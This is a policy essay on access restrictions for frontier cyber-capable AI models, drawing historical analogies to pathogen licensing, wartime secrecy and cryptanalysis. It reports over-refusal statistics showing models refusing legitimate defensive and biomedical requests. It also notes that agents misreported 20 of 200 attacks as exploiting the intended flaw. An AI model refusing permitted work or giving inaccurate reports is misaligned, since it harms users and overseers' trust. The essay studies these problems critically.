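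The agents also made mistakes that were easy to miss. In an early run they reported 200 successful attacks, but human reviewers found that 20 of these exploited a flaw other than the intended one. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check.

The freelancer can read about this mistake and avoid it, but reading won't teach her to notice when an agent's report looks wrong. Reviewers learn that by going through hundreds of reports. She can get some of this practice with public or open-weight models, but how much carries over depends on whether stronger models make the same kinds of mistake.

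### Claims that outsiders can't check

Experts also learn by testing each other's claims, which is hard when few of them have the evidence. The US government's export controls of June 2026 followed a research paper on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had privately shared the paper with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it, so at first most specialists who wanted to judge the danger had to rely on her description.

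Practitioners who have access to a model may still not get the help they need from it. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tested Anthropic's public model on medical questions. The model refused some standard exam questions on subjects like anatomy and pharmacology, and it refused to diagnose rare inherited diseases from routine lists of symptoms. The paper concludes that either Anthropic's biology filter reaches far beyond its stated purpose or the refusals come from a safeguard the company has not described, but nobody could tell which from the model's answers alone.

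The results for GPT‑6 Cyber vary in how easily outsiders can check them. OpenAI says that the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, and that Mozilla has fixed more than 60 of them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, confirmed that the model had found serious flaws and helped with the fixes. Mozilla is an early user of the model, but it knows its own browser and has little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in it.

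Outside support for the Linux results is weaker. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel, as saying that fixes now seem to arrive faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". His remark is consistent with OpenAI's account, but he does not say which model found the flaws.

The benchmark scores have the least support. In OpenAI's own test, GPT‑6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym and its predecessor scored 32.1%. Any competent programmer can confirm that a flaw was real once it is public, but only someone with access to the model can repeat a benchmark, so the freelancer can't find out for herself how far behind she is.

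### Newcomers without a record

Beginners face a further problem because some admission rules require past achievements. According to CNA, Anthropic's lowest cyber tier accepts researchers "with a record of reported vulnerabilities". Without a strong model, a beginner has to build that record in software that approved users have already searched with better tools. Firefox, for example, had been searched with several generations of frontier models before GPT‑6 Cyber examined it, so the easy flaws were probably gone.

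Using a weaker public model may not help excluded practitioners much. Otto (2026), in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*, reports that some open-source maintainers have received so many AI-generated reports that they no longer accept them. A beginner could find a real flaw with a public model and still get no credit.

The evidence so far suggests that beginners face a low barrier at entry level and a much higher one further up. Mosk found that newcomers accounted for most of the increase in outside reports to Glasswing members. OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, has admitted at least one hobbyist who only uploaded a photo of his driving licence. Most of the upper tiers also require a beginner to have an employer.

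### Methods that no person learns

Some expertise may exist only inside the model. OpenAI's researchers found the ten new techniques in a sample of 166 attacks, less than a fifth of the number of flaws (948). Attacks outside the sample may contain more new techniques. A reviewer can confirm that an attack works without recognising that the method is new.

How serious this loss of knowledge is depends on whether models invent attack methods or recombine known ones. Experts still disagree about which they do, according to the research group Epoch AI, cited in Leon's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber to Find Vulnerabilities Before Hackers Do*. A skilled person without access to the model could probably reconstruct a new combination of familiar steps, but a truly new idea would be harder to recover.

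Approved users can also miss the chance to learn. The security company Dragos put a frontier model on the network of a mock power plant and told it almost nothing. Dragos reports that the model separated the industrial equipment from the ordinary computers by itself and then found two unknown flaws in engineering software. A human tester would have learned how such a network is laid out, but someone who is told only about the two flaws can repair them without learning much about power plants.

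Expertise can also move from people into the model. When OpenAI announced its plan to train on Daybreak Blue sessions, some users feared that the company would use their work to build a competitor to their businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that the company wanted the data to prevent abuse, not to train on defenders' work. If a company did train on such sessions, an approved user's methods could reach other customers without anyone publishing them.

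### What is known about excluded users

Most of the evidence concerns refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American students defend computer networks. Models refused defensive requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a computer harder to attack), 34.3% for malware analysis and 22.7% for vulnerability assessment. Models refused more often when users said they had permission, possibly because the models treated this as a trick.

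Biologists have a similar problem. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave models routine research tasks and tasks that experts had designed as threats. When the requests were direct, the models refused the legitimate ones more often. In most combinations of model and software tested, the provider's filter caused more of these refusals than the model itself did. The filters stopped useful work without reliably detecting the threats, which is bad for safety as well as for biologists.

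Neither result measures lost knowledge. A student who gets no help with hardening a server loses time in the competition, but may learn more by doing it alone. The figures in *Defensive Refusal Bias* also date from March 2026, before most of the current tiers existed. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises organisations to monitor how often models refuse them. If organisations published these refusal rates, it would be easier to tell whether the tiers have solved the problem.

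Max Justicz's experience suggests that a limited tier can still keep a skilled person close to the frontier. Justicz, the hobbyist with the driving licence, mainly works as head of technology at a robotics start-up. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, reports that Justicz used GPT‑5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue to find a severe flaw in software maintained by the Debian project. The flaw, which Debian has since patched, could have let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux.

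Justicz pointed the model at code where he had found a flaw years earlier and asked it to find others at least as bad. It found this one in two hours. He says he spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits, an amount many freelancers could afford. But he knew from his earlier work where to look, and someone without that background might have spent the same money and found nothing. He thinks a less restricted model would have found more, and that OpenAI has recently made Daybreak Blue worse at finding flaws.

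The top tier seems to be pulling ahead quickly. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* notes that OpenAI compared its 948 Linux attacks with the 24 developed by GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, an increase of about forty-fold over a model that first reached approved users in May. Some of the increase may come from a larger budget or better organised agents, and TechRadar thought OpenAI's report read like marketing.

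Prize competitions give a rough idea of what this could mean for the freelancer. Google's kernelCTF programme pays people who break into a specially protected version of Linux. In 2026 it had accepted 26 attacks that used previously unknown flaws to gain full control. OpenAI's agents produced 21 such attacks in 112 hours for $32,936, or about $1,570 each, and OpenAI estimated that the attacks would earn about $1.5 million in prizes. That estimate may be too high, because OpenAI used an adapted version of the programme's kernel and Google had not accepted the 21 attacks.

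Even if the true value were a tenth of that, the agents would earn several times what they cost. Someone else could claim the prize before a freelancer who needs weeks for one attack. She would be as skilled as before but earn less. If she then left for other work, her skill would start to decay, so falling behind can lead to the first kind of loss.

All this evidence is indirect. Nobody appears to have surveyed excluded security researchers or biologists about what they can no longer do or learn. SANS, a security training organisation, surveyed security teams about their use of AI and found that 63% of leaders had moved their priority towards using AI for defence over the past year, but the survey was not about exclusion. For AI safety researchers, the evidence is mainly complaints, such as those about the undisclosed limits in Claude Fable 5.

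### When people with access lose skill

Access to AI can also weaken people's skills. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths. They looked only at examinations the doctors did without the system, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

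Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

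The result is worrying because missed adenomas can harm patients, but the study was not randomized. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the season may have affected the result. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) had a more encouraging result. It compared endoscopists who had trained with AI with others who had trained conventionally, and found that training with AI improved the quality of their later examinations. But the study included only six doctors, so a few talented individuals could explain the difference.

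A study of programmers provides stronger evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those who used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average. Participants who asked it for explanations learned more than those who had it do the work. The quiz came soon after a short task, so the study does not show what happens over months of use.

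*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final part. They may have been weaker to begin with, although people also asked more often when help was cheaper. An access scheme that gives its members generous free credits could have a similar effect.

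Not everyone seems to be affected equally. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. It found that users whose practice records showed more of a particular pattern improved more slowly, except for those who had qualified for elite competitions. The study suggests that these competitions, which ban AI, select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. A gatekeeper could likewise test some applicants without AI, since a list of past finds no longer shows how much of the work was their own.

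If these results carry over to cybersecurity, exclusion may preserve the freelancer's manual skill but leave her behind in using the newest tools. Approved users would learn to direct and check large groups of agents but might become worse at finding flaws themselves.

The manual skill would still be useful when models are unavailable, as happened in June when Anthropic disabled its two strongest. Checking a model's work also takes people who understand that work, like the reviewers who caught the 20 mislabelled Linux attacks. But the freelancer will keep her skill only if somebody pays her to use it. Exclusion therefore protects manual skill only while there is enough manual work, and the kernelCTF figures suggest that there may soon be much less.

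### What a convincing study would measure

Existing data can't show how large these effects are. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that records of AI use cover many people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Controlled experiments can show whether people gain new skills, but they involve far fewer people.

If OpenAI had used a lottery to decide which of its equally qualified Daybreak Red customers got GPT‑6 Cyber first, researchers could have compared them with those who had to wait, because only chance would have separated the two groups.

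Each participant would take a test without AI at the start and another at the end. Everyone would then take a final test with the newest model, after a short introduction to it. The following scores are invented:

| Group | Without AI, at the start | Without AI, at the end | With the newest model, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 54 | 85 |
| Waiting | 60 | 60 | 70 |

In this example, approved users lost six points of manual skill, while the people who waited kept theirs but were 15 points behind with the new model. A study that measured only manual skill would therefore find that exclusion helps practitioners, and one that measured only performance with the new model would find that it harms them. Repeating the final test a month after everyone had access would show how quickly the second group caught up. If the gap closed within weeks, falling behind would be a much smaller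 harm than the 15-point difference suggests.

The study would not have to be very large. It would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and about 250 in each to detect a difference half that size. It would need more if whole companies entered the lottery together, because colleagues tend to have similar skills. The study should also report results for beginners and experts separately, as *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* does for doctors of different experience.

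The length of the wait is a harder problem. A few weeks may be long enough to measure whether defenders fall behind, but not whether their knowledge decays, and keeping qualified defenders out for a year just to study them would be difficult to justify. Researchers could instead use the gatekeeper's records to follow applicants who narrowly passed or narrowly failed the entry check, since the two groups should be similar. They would have to test people before the model's launch to compare the results with a world where nobody has it.

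To measure concealment, which skill tests can't do, researchers would need a confidential list of the techniques that approved users had learned from the model. They could ask excluded specialists which ones they already knew, and ask again after six months and a year. The share still unknown to the specialists would directly measure hidden expertise. OpenAI has taken the first step by showing its ten techniques to outside experts, and in a year it could ask other experts whether they have learned any of them.

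## What earlier licensing and secrecy rules did to knowledge

Governments and companies restricted dangerous or valuable knowledge long before AI. Some of these restrictions are natural experiments, in which an event such as a war cuts some people off from knowledge and leaves similar people unaffected. Comparing the two groups can show how restrictions affect research, which nobody has yet measured for AI schemes.

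| Case | Who lost access | What they lost | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pathogen rules | Scientists without government approval | Samples of dangerous organisms | Since the early 2000s |
| Patent secrecy in the Second World War | Nearly everyone except the inventor and the government | Descriptions of new inventions | Months to about five years |
| The First World War | Scientists on each side | Recent research from the other side | From 1914 into the post-war years |
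| Celera's gene data | Researchers who did not accept the company's terms | Human gene sequences | Up to two years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | Researchers outside IBM and the National Security Agency | A method of attacking ciphers | About 16 years |

None of these results applies directly to AI, because most of the cases concern information and an AI model is a tool. The restrictions also lasted much longer than the few months' head start that approved users of cyber models have.

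### Licensing dangerous pathogens

In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a laboratory supply company. He used forged letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). The supplier approved the order and became suspicious only when he phoned to complain that the vials had not arrived. No law prohibited him from having the bacteria, so he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

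Congress then made laboratories register before they sent or received certain pathogens, but not if they merely kept them. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, the FBI asked which laboratories had the bacterium and got a list that was probably incomplete. Two laws, passed in 2001 and 2002, extended the rules to anyone who possesses or uses a "select agent", an organism or toxin on an official list that includes anthrax, Ebola and ricin. Access now works like this:

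1. A laboratory registers with the government.
2. It names the people who need the agents for their work and submits identifying details, such as fingerprints.
3. The FBI searches its records for anything that disqualifies them by law, such as a conviction for a serious crime, unlawful drug use or a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces.
4. Health or agriculture officials approve or refuse each person.
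5. Officials inspect the laboratory and decide on each transfer of an agent in advance. The laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved people at the end of 2024. That year it granted 4,210 approvals and barred 18 people, or about one for every 234 approvals. The criteria are public and mostly factual, so laboratories can avoid putting forward people who would fail. But a clean record is weak evidence of good intentions. The anthrax in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, and checks on outsiders would not have stopped someone who already worked there.

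*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compares American papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002 to examine how the rules affected research. The control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover.

After 2002, more scientists published more papers in the field, and more institutions worked together. The researchers had expected the work to become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, but it didn't. However, authors left the field at a higher rate than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

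Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Rules on possessing the bacterium should have affected that anthrax work the least, so they may not explain the decline.

The largest change was in the cost of research. The table uses the figures that Morse reports from the study.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper afterwards, compared with before |
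|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If costs would have risen as much as they did for *Klebsiella* anyway, the remaining increase is a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, instead reported that the figures for *Klebsiella*, the control, stayed the same. If so, a general rise in costs would not explain any of the increase for anthrax or Ebola.

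The rules are only part of that explanation. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research or the cost of laboratory animals and high-containment laboratories. Universities were paying a growing share of salaries from research grants. Government funding also rose after 2001, and new money can take years to produce papers.

Surveys support the claim that the rules burdened scientists. In 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. Yet in a later survey, 93.4% of respondents agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

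This evidence mainly concerns people inside the system. It leaves out scientists who could not get approval or who gave up before publishing anything. Paper counts also don't measure the loss of material. The scientists Casadevall and Relman suggested that many curators had destroyed their microbe collections instead of registering them. The government tried to find new homes for unwanted collections, but nobody knows how many disappeared. If a laboratory destroys the only sample of an unusual strain, later researchers can't get it back.

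The number of approved people has fallen by about a third since 2012, when it was 13,171, and the number of institutions has fallen from over 400. The rules may have discouraged scientists, but laboratories may also have finished their projects or stopped storing agents they no longer needed.

The growth after 2002 shows that a field can expand even when the government checks everyone who handles its most dangerous material. But anthrax and Ebola researchers had two advantages that excluded AI users often lack. The government paid for much of the expansion, and the rules left published research open. A biologist without approval could still read the same anthrax papers as approved researchers. If approved AI users publish little of what they learn, excluded users will be worse off than that biologist.

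### Inventions kept secret in wartime

In July 1940, Congress gave the US patent office the power to keep inventions secret if publishing them might harm the country's defence. Inventors who received a secrecy order could not appeal against it, or disclose the invention without permission. From 1941, those who broke the rules could face two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders during the war, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

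Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied how secrecy affected later inventions. Officials chose the most important inventions for secrecy, so he could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones. Secret patents eventually received over 1.5 times as many citations from later patents as the average patent of the same kind and year.

Gross used the fact that the patent office lifted nearly all its secrecy orders on the same day, 30 November 1945. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years by then, and one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared both groups with ordinary patents from the same field and year.

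For example, suppose later inventors cite 60% of ordinary patents from both 1940 and 1945, 55% of the secret patents from 1940, and 70% of those from 1945. The secret patents from 1940, which stayed secret longer, have a citation rate five percentage points below that of ordinary patents from the same year, while the rate for those from 1945 is ten points above. If officials chose equally important inventions for secrecy in both years, the 15-point difference is the effect of the longer secrecy.

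Gross found a similar pattern among inventors who did not work for the government's wartime research office. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940. As a check, he repeated the comparison with patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open, and found no such pattern.

He also found no effect on inventors who did work for the research office. They could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, and this may have kept later work going. But the government was also their customer, so sharing may not fully explain the result.

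The gap in citations came mainly from inventions filed three or four years later and faded after that. This suggests that researchers took up the secret inventions once they could read about them, but only after what Gross calls a "lost generation" of follow-on work.

The firms took longer to recover. Those that had received secrecy orders for a large share of their patent applications were less likely to patent in the same field after the war, at least until 1960. The effect was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. These firms may have stopped inventing, or they may have kept their inventions as trade secrets. Gross thinks they probably cut back on research, because a move to trade secrets should have been more common among large firms.

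Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy. In the 1949 edition, the two groups did not differ significantly.

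The wartime secrecy orders on patents seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Once the orders ended in 1945, new technical words from the secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books. But other wartime security measures were also in place, and books do not show what enemy engineers had learned from spies or worked out for themselves.

The study's main weakness is its use of citations. The patent office began printing them only in 1947, so Gross could not count the earliest follow-on inventions. Patent examiners also chose most of them, so the citations show which inventions were related but not what an inventor had read.

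A secrecy order prevented an inventor from disclosing his own work, whereas an AI access scheme leaves excluded practitioners free to publish what they find. The closer comparison is with discoveries that approved users keep confidential, such as the ten attack techniques from OpenAI's Linux project. Secrecy delayed patents from 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years on average, five times as long as a six-month head start. The loss to other researchers should be much smaller than in Gross's study if approved users publish their techniques when the head start ends, but it could be similar if they keep them secret for years.

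### Scientists cut off from foreign research

The First World War cut scientists off from research on the opposing side. Journals from enemy countries arrived very late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted those from Germany and its partners. German scientists had won more than 40% of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, so Allied scientists lost contact with much of the best research.

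*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) analysed publications in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After the First World War began in 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the opposing side fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home.

Scientists seem to have cited less of the other side's newer work because they didn't know about it. If they had been refusing to cite their enemies for political reasons, citations to the other side's pre-war research would also have fallen disproportionately, but they did not.

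The researchers measured the effect on output by comparing scientists who had relied on leading research from the other side with those who had relied on leading research from home. American biochemists were in the first group and American biologists in the second. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'.

The war could have reduced the biochemists' output in other ways, for example by drawing them into weapons research. But the overall results were the same when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, who were the most involved in such work. They also collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who depended on foreign research had not died at a higher rate. The study can't separate the effect of losing journals from that of losing conferences and collaboration, because the scientists lost all three.

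When scientists lost access to research, those who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers saw their productivity fall at least twice as much as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. If the same is true of AI models, an open-weight model slightly behind the best one may be a poor substitute for it.

Scientists with above-median productivity lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest. Part of this gap is expected, since someone who writes ten papers a year has more to lose than someone who writes one. But it may also mean that skilled people make better use of new knowledge, so shutting out a few excellent security researchers could do disproportionate harm.

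For most excluded AI users, the loss should be well below 30%. Scientists in 1916 got little new work from enemy countries for years, whereas a security researcher today can download a better open-weight model every few months and read whatever approved users publish. The 30% figure would be more relevant if the best models stayed restricted for years and approved users also stopped publishing.

### Human genes behind a company's terms

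The restriction on Celera's gene data was much shorter, lasting up to two years. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* explains that a public project and the private company Celera were both sequencing the human genome in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Celera held intellectual property rights over the genes it sequenced first, but each gene became free for everyone once the public project had sequenced it too.

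Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated that Celera's intellectual property rights over genes led to about 20% to 30% less later research and product development than if those genes had always been public.

The effect persisted after Celera's rights ended. While the rights were in force, scientists choosing a gene to study could often pick a public one instead. Their work probably made the public genes better understood and more attractive to the next researchers. Wartime inventors may have had more reason to return to radar, because they had nothing equivalent to work on.

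Celera's genes might have attracted less research anyway if they were less important for medicine. Williams found the reduction using several comparison methods, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule out every difference between the genes.

The Celera case suggests that even a short restriction can do lasting harm. If excluded security teams spend six months building their tools around an open-weight model, some may keep using it after the stronger model becomes available. But switching AI models is usually easier than switching research fields. Security researchers without the best model can also still look for flaws with other models or by hand, whereas a scientist can't study a gene without its sequence. The lasting effect of an AI restriction is therefore likely to be smaller, unless the restriction also determines which problems people learn to work on.

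### A method of attack that stayed secret for years

Insiders can keep an important method to themselves for a long time, as they did with differential cryptanalysis. In the 1970s, IBM, with advice from the NSA, designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 to protect unclassified data. The cipher was public, but IBM and the NSA did not explain how they had chosen its S-boxes, eight tables that replace groups of bits with other bits. Some outside researchers suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

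In fact, IBM had chosen the tables to resist differential cryptanalysis, which tries to discover a cipher's secret key by comparing how it encrypts slightly different messages. In simplified form, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages. The two messages in each pair always differ in the same bits.
2. The cipher mixes in the key by flipping each bit of the message where the key has a 1. This changes both messages but not the difference between them. With the key 0110, for example, 1010 becomes 1100 and 1000 becomes 1110. The messages differed only in the third bit before this step, and they still do.
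3. The tables do change the difference, but they produce some differences more often than others.
4. The cipher repeats its steps in several rounds. The attacker works out which difference is most likely to appear just before the last round.
5. The attacker guesses part of the key for the last round and uses the guess to undo that round. A correct guess will produce the predicted difference unusually often.

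DES has 16 rounds, so the choice of tables matters a great deal. If the predicted difference has a one-in-two chance of surviving each of the first 15 rounds, about one pair in 33,000 (2¹⁵) will follow the prediction, and the attacker can easily collect enough pairs. If the chance is one in ten, only one pair in 10¹⁵ will.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, around 1990. They found that IBM's Data Encryption Standard (DES) resisted it surprisingly well, and that small changes to the cipher's substitution tables could make it much weaker. Their attack on the full cipher needed about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen messages, far too many for most attackers to obtain. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, confirmed that the team had known about the method in 1974. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept its reasons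 for the design of the tables secret because they would have revealed how the attack worked.

The secrecy may have protected the NSA's ability to read messages that other countries encrypted with weaker ciphers. It also kept the method from criminals and foreign spies who had not discovered it themselves. Users of DES lost little protection, since IBM had already strengthened the cipher.

People who designed other ciphers lost more, because they could not test their work against an attack they didn't know about. FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987, turned out to be highly vulnerable to that attack. The secrecy also damaged trust, because outsiders could not tell that the NSA had helped strengthen the tables.

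Publication also revealed gaps in the insiders' knowledge. In 1993, Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that needs fewer messages to break DES. IBM had not designed the tables to resist it, which suggests that the team did not know about it. A larger group of researchers might have found it sooner if they had known about differential cryptanalysis in the 1970s.

The secrecy probably did civilian security more harm than good by the late 1980s, when more companies and researchers were designing their own ciphers. Its benefits to American intelligence are unknown, so nobody can fully weigh them against the harm. There is also no way to know how civilian research would have developed if IBM had published the method. Few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s, so open researchers might still have needed years to make use of it.

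An AI company can also protect one product without explaining the attack. OpenAI can help the Linux maintainers fix flaws in Linux while keeping its new techniques secret, but then the makers of other operating systems won't know what to guard against. Rival developers are only months behind, so such a secret is unlikely to last 16 years, but even one year could matter if other software has the same weakness and attackers discover the technique before its makers do.

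### Knowledge that insiders can lose

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 paper on nuclear weapons, based partly on interviews with weapons designers, that insiders can lose knowledge too. The basic physics of a nuclear bomb is widely known, but designers also need to judge which calculations to trust and which small changes could make a weapon fail. Written records contain only part of that skill, which designers learned by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with test results.

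If a country stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough, its experienced designers would retire without training successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the country might then have to reinvent part of what it once knew. Secrecy makes this more likely because outsiders never learn the skill and so can't preserve or teach it.

The history of nuclear programmes gives the argument some support. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies about the American plutonium bomb but still needed about four years after the war to test a similar one. But some of that time went into producing plutonium, so a lack of skill does not explain the whole delay.

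The interviews are also imperfect evidence. The American laboratories faced an uncertain future after the Cold War, and their designers had a reason to describe their skill as hard to replace. No major nuclear power has stopped all its weapons work for a generation, so the argument has not been fully tested.

A saved AI model can preserve some abilities better than a retired designer can, because the file stays the same over time. But saving the model doesn't preserve people's ability to judge its work, and a small group of approved users could lose much of that ability when a few experts leave.

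Nuclear designers would lose their skill over decades, as a generation of experts retired, whereas a typical head start lasts only months. But if developers keep renewing the head start, the same small group could for many years remain the only people with experience of the strongest systems.

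## Rules that limit both harms and how to judge a scheme

With an expiry date, a restriction would end on a fixed day unless someone showed that it was still necessary, which would interrupt a head start that developers keep renewing. Other rules would help refused applicants, make findings public and train newcomers. All these rules have drawbacks, and some conflict with each other.

### An expiry date for every restriction

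A restriction prevents less harm as attackers get the capability elsewhere. In the earlier hypothetical example, open release would let attackers do $100 million of harm a month. The restriction stopped 60% of that harm and cost defenders $32 million a month, so it is worth keeping only while it stops more than 32% of the harm.

Suppose rival models reduce the share that the restriction stops by six percentage points a month, to 36% after four months and 30% after five. The restriction would start to do more harm than good after about five months, so the gatekeeper should review it after about four. If the gatekeeper waited a year, the restriction would do more harm than good for about seven months.

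American patent law has a similar rule. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a secrecy order normally lapses after one year unless an agency decides the national interest still requires it. But more than 5,000 orders were in force in recent years, far more than the patent office issues in a year, so agencies seem to renew many of them routinely. An expiry date would probably work better if an outside panel had to approve each renewal and publish its reasons.

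The main danger is that a restriction lapses because nobody finished the review. An open-weight model cannot be recalled once it is released, so if reviewers miss the deadline for one of the most dangerous capabilities, the scheme should accept more applicants rather than release the capability to everyone.

### Criteria, reasons and appeals

Published criteria make it harder for a gatekeeper to favour well-connected applicants. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview. A small water utility is unlikely to gain access by lobbying.

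Anthropic now publishes the main grounds on which it turns organisations down. OpenAI lists broader factors, including an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a phrase a reviewer could use to justify almost any decision.

Giving applicants reasons for refusal lets honest ones correct mistakes. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes passing the identity check and still being unable to get access. OpenAI's support staff couldn't explain why. A colleague on the same team got approval after trying several devices, so the researcher suspected a software fault.

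In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user who had been in Daybreak Blue for more than a month lost access because of a technical error by OpenAI. The user reapplied on the company's advice and failed the new check. Two complaints don't show how common such cases are, but neither applicant could tell whether the cause was a fault, a missing document or a real objection.

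A gatekeeper could sort refusals into a few categories, such as an unreadable document, an unconfirmed employer or work outside the scheme's scope. This would take little effort, but an impostor would learn which part of a false application had failed.

An independent appeal limits the gatekeeper's power over people who have nowhere else to go. Approved users of Anthropic's programme have a partial version. They can contest a block they consider a mistake through a form that the company's staff will review, according to an Anthropic letter that Fintable (2026) reproduces. The independent panel described earlier would also cover refused applications. Its main drawback is the time reviewers would have to spend.

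In August, OpenAI allowed no second attempt after a failed check, but by November applicants could try again if the verification page offered the option.

### Outside audits and a second gatekeeper

Published criteria don't show whether a gatekeeper follows them. An auditor could find out by re-examining a random sample of decisions. Suppose the gatekeeper refuses 1,500 applicants. The auditor picks 200 of them at random, gathers more evidence and finds that 160, or 80%, were legitimate. That suggests about 1,200 of the 1,500 were legitimate.

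If nearly all of the 8,500 approved applicants are legitimate too, the gatekeeper refused about 12% of legitimate applicants (1,200 out of 9,700). The sampling error is about one percentage point either way, so a sample of 200 is large enough. The auditor would need to see confidential applications and should not depend on the gatekeeper for its next contract.

A second gatekeeper protects users when the first one fails. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic frustrated customers across the cyber and technology sectors when it disabled two models in June. A customer with access to another company's cyber models could have continued working. However, a second gatekeeper also means that users have to apply twice and attackers get another chance to get in.

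### Keeping knowledge in circulation

Disclosure deadlines limit how long approved users can keep discoveries to themselves. Anthropic already has one for serious flaws, but a deadline for techniques is harder to set. A company that promised to publish only after every affected product was safe might never publish.

A more practical rule would require publication once the makers of the products known to be affected have fixed them, or after one year at the latest. An outside panel could grant extensions. However, some attackers will learn the technique from the publication and try it on products that nobody has checked.

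Even while a technique is secret, a company can prove that it has a record of it:

1. The company writes a full description of the technique and adds a long random number.
2. It runs this text through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text or find a different text with the same code.
3. It publishes the code with the date.
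4. When the secrecy ends, it publishes the text, and anyone can check that the text produces the same code.

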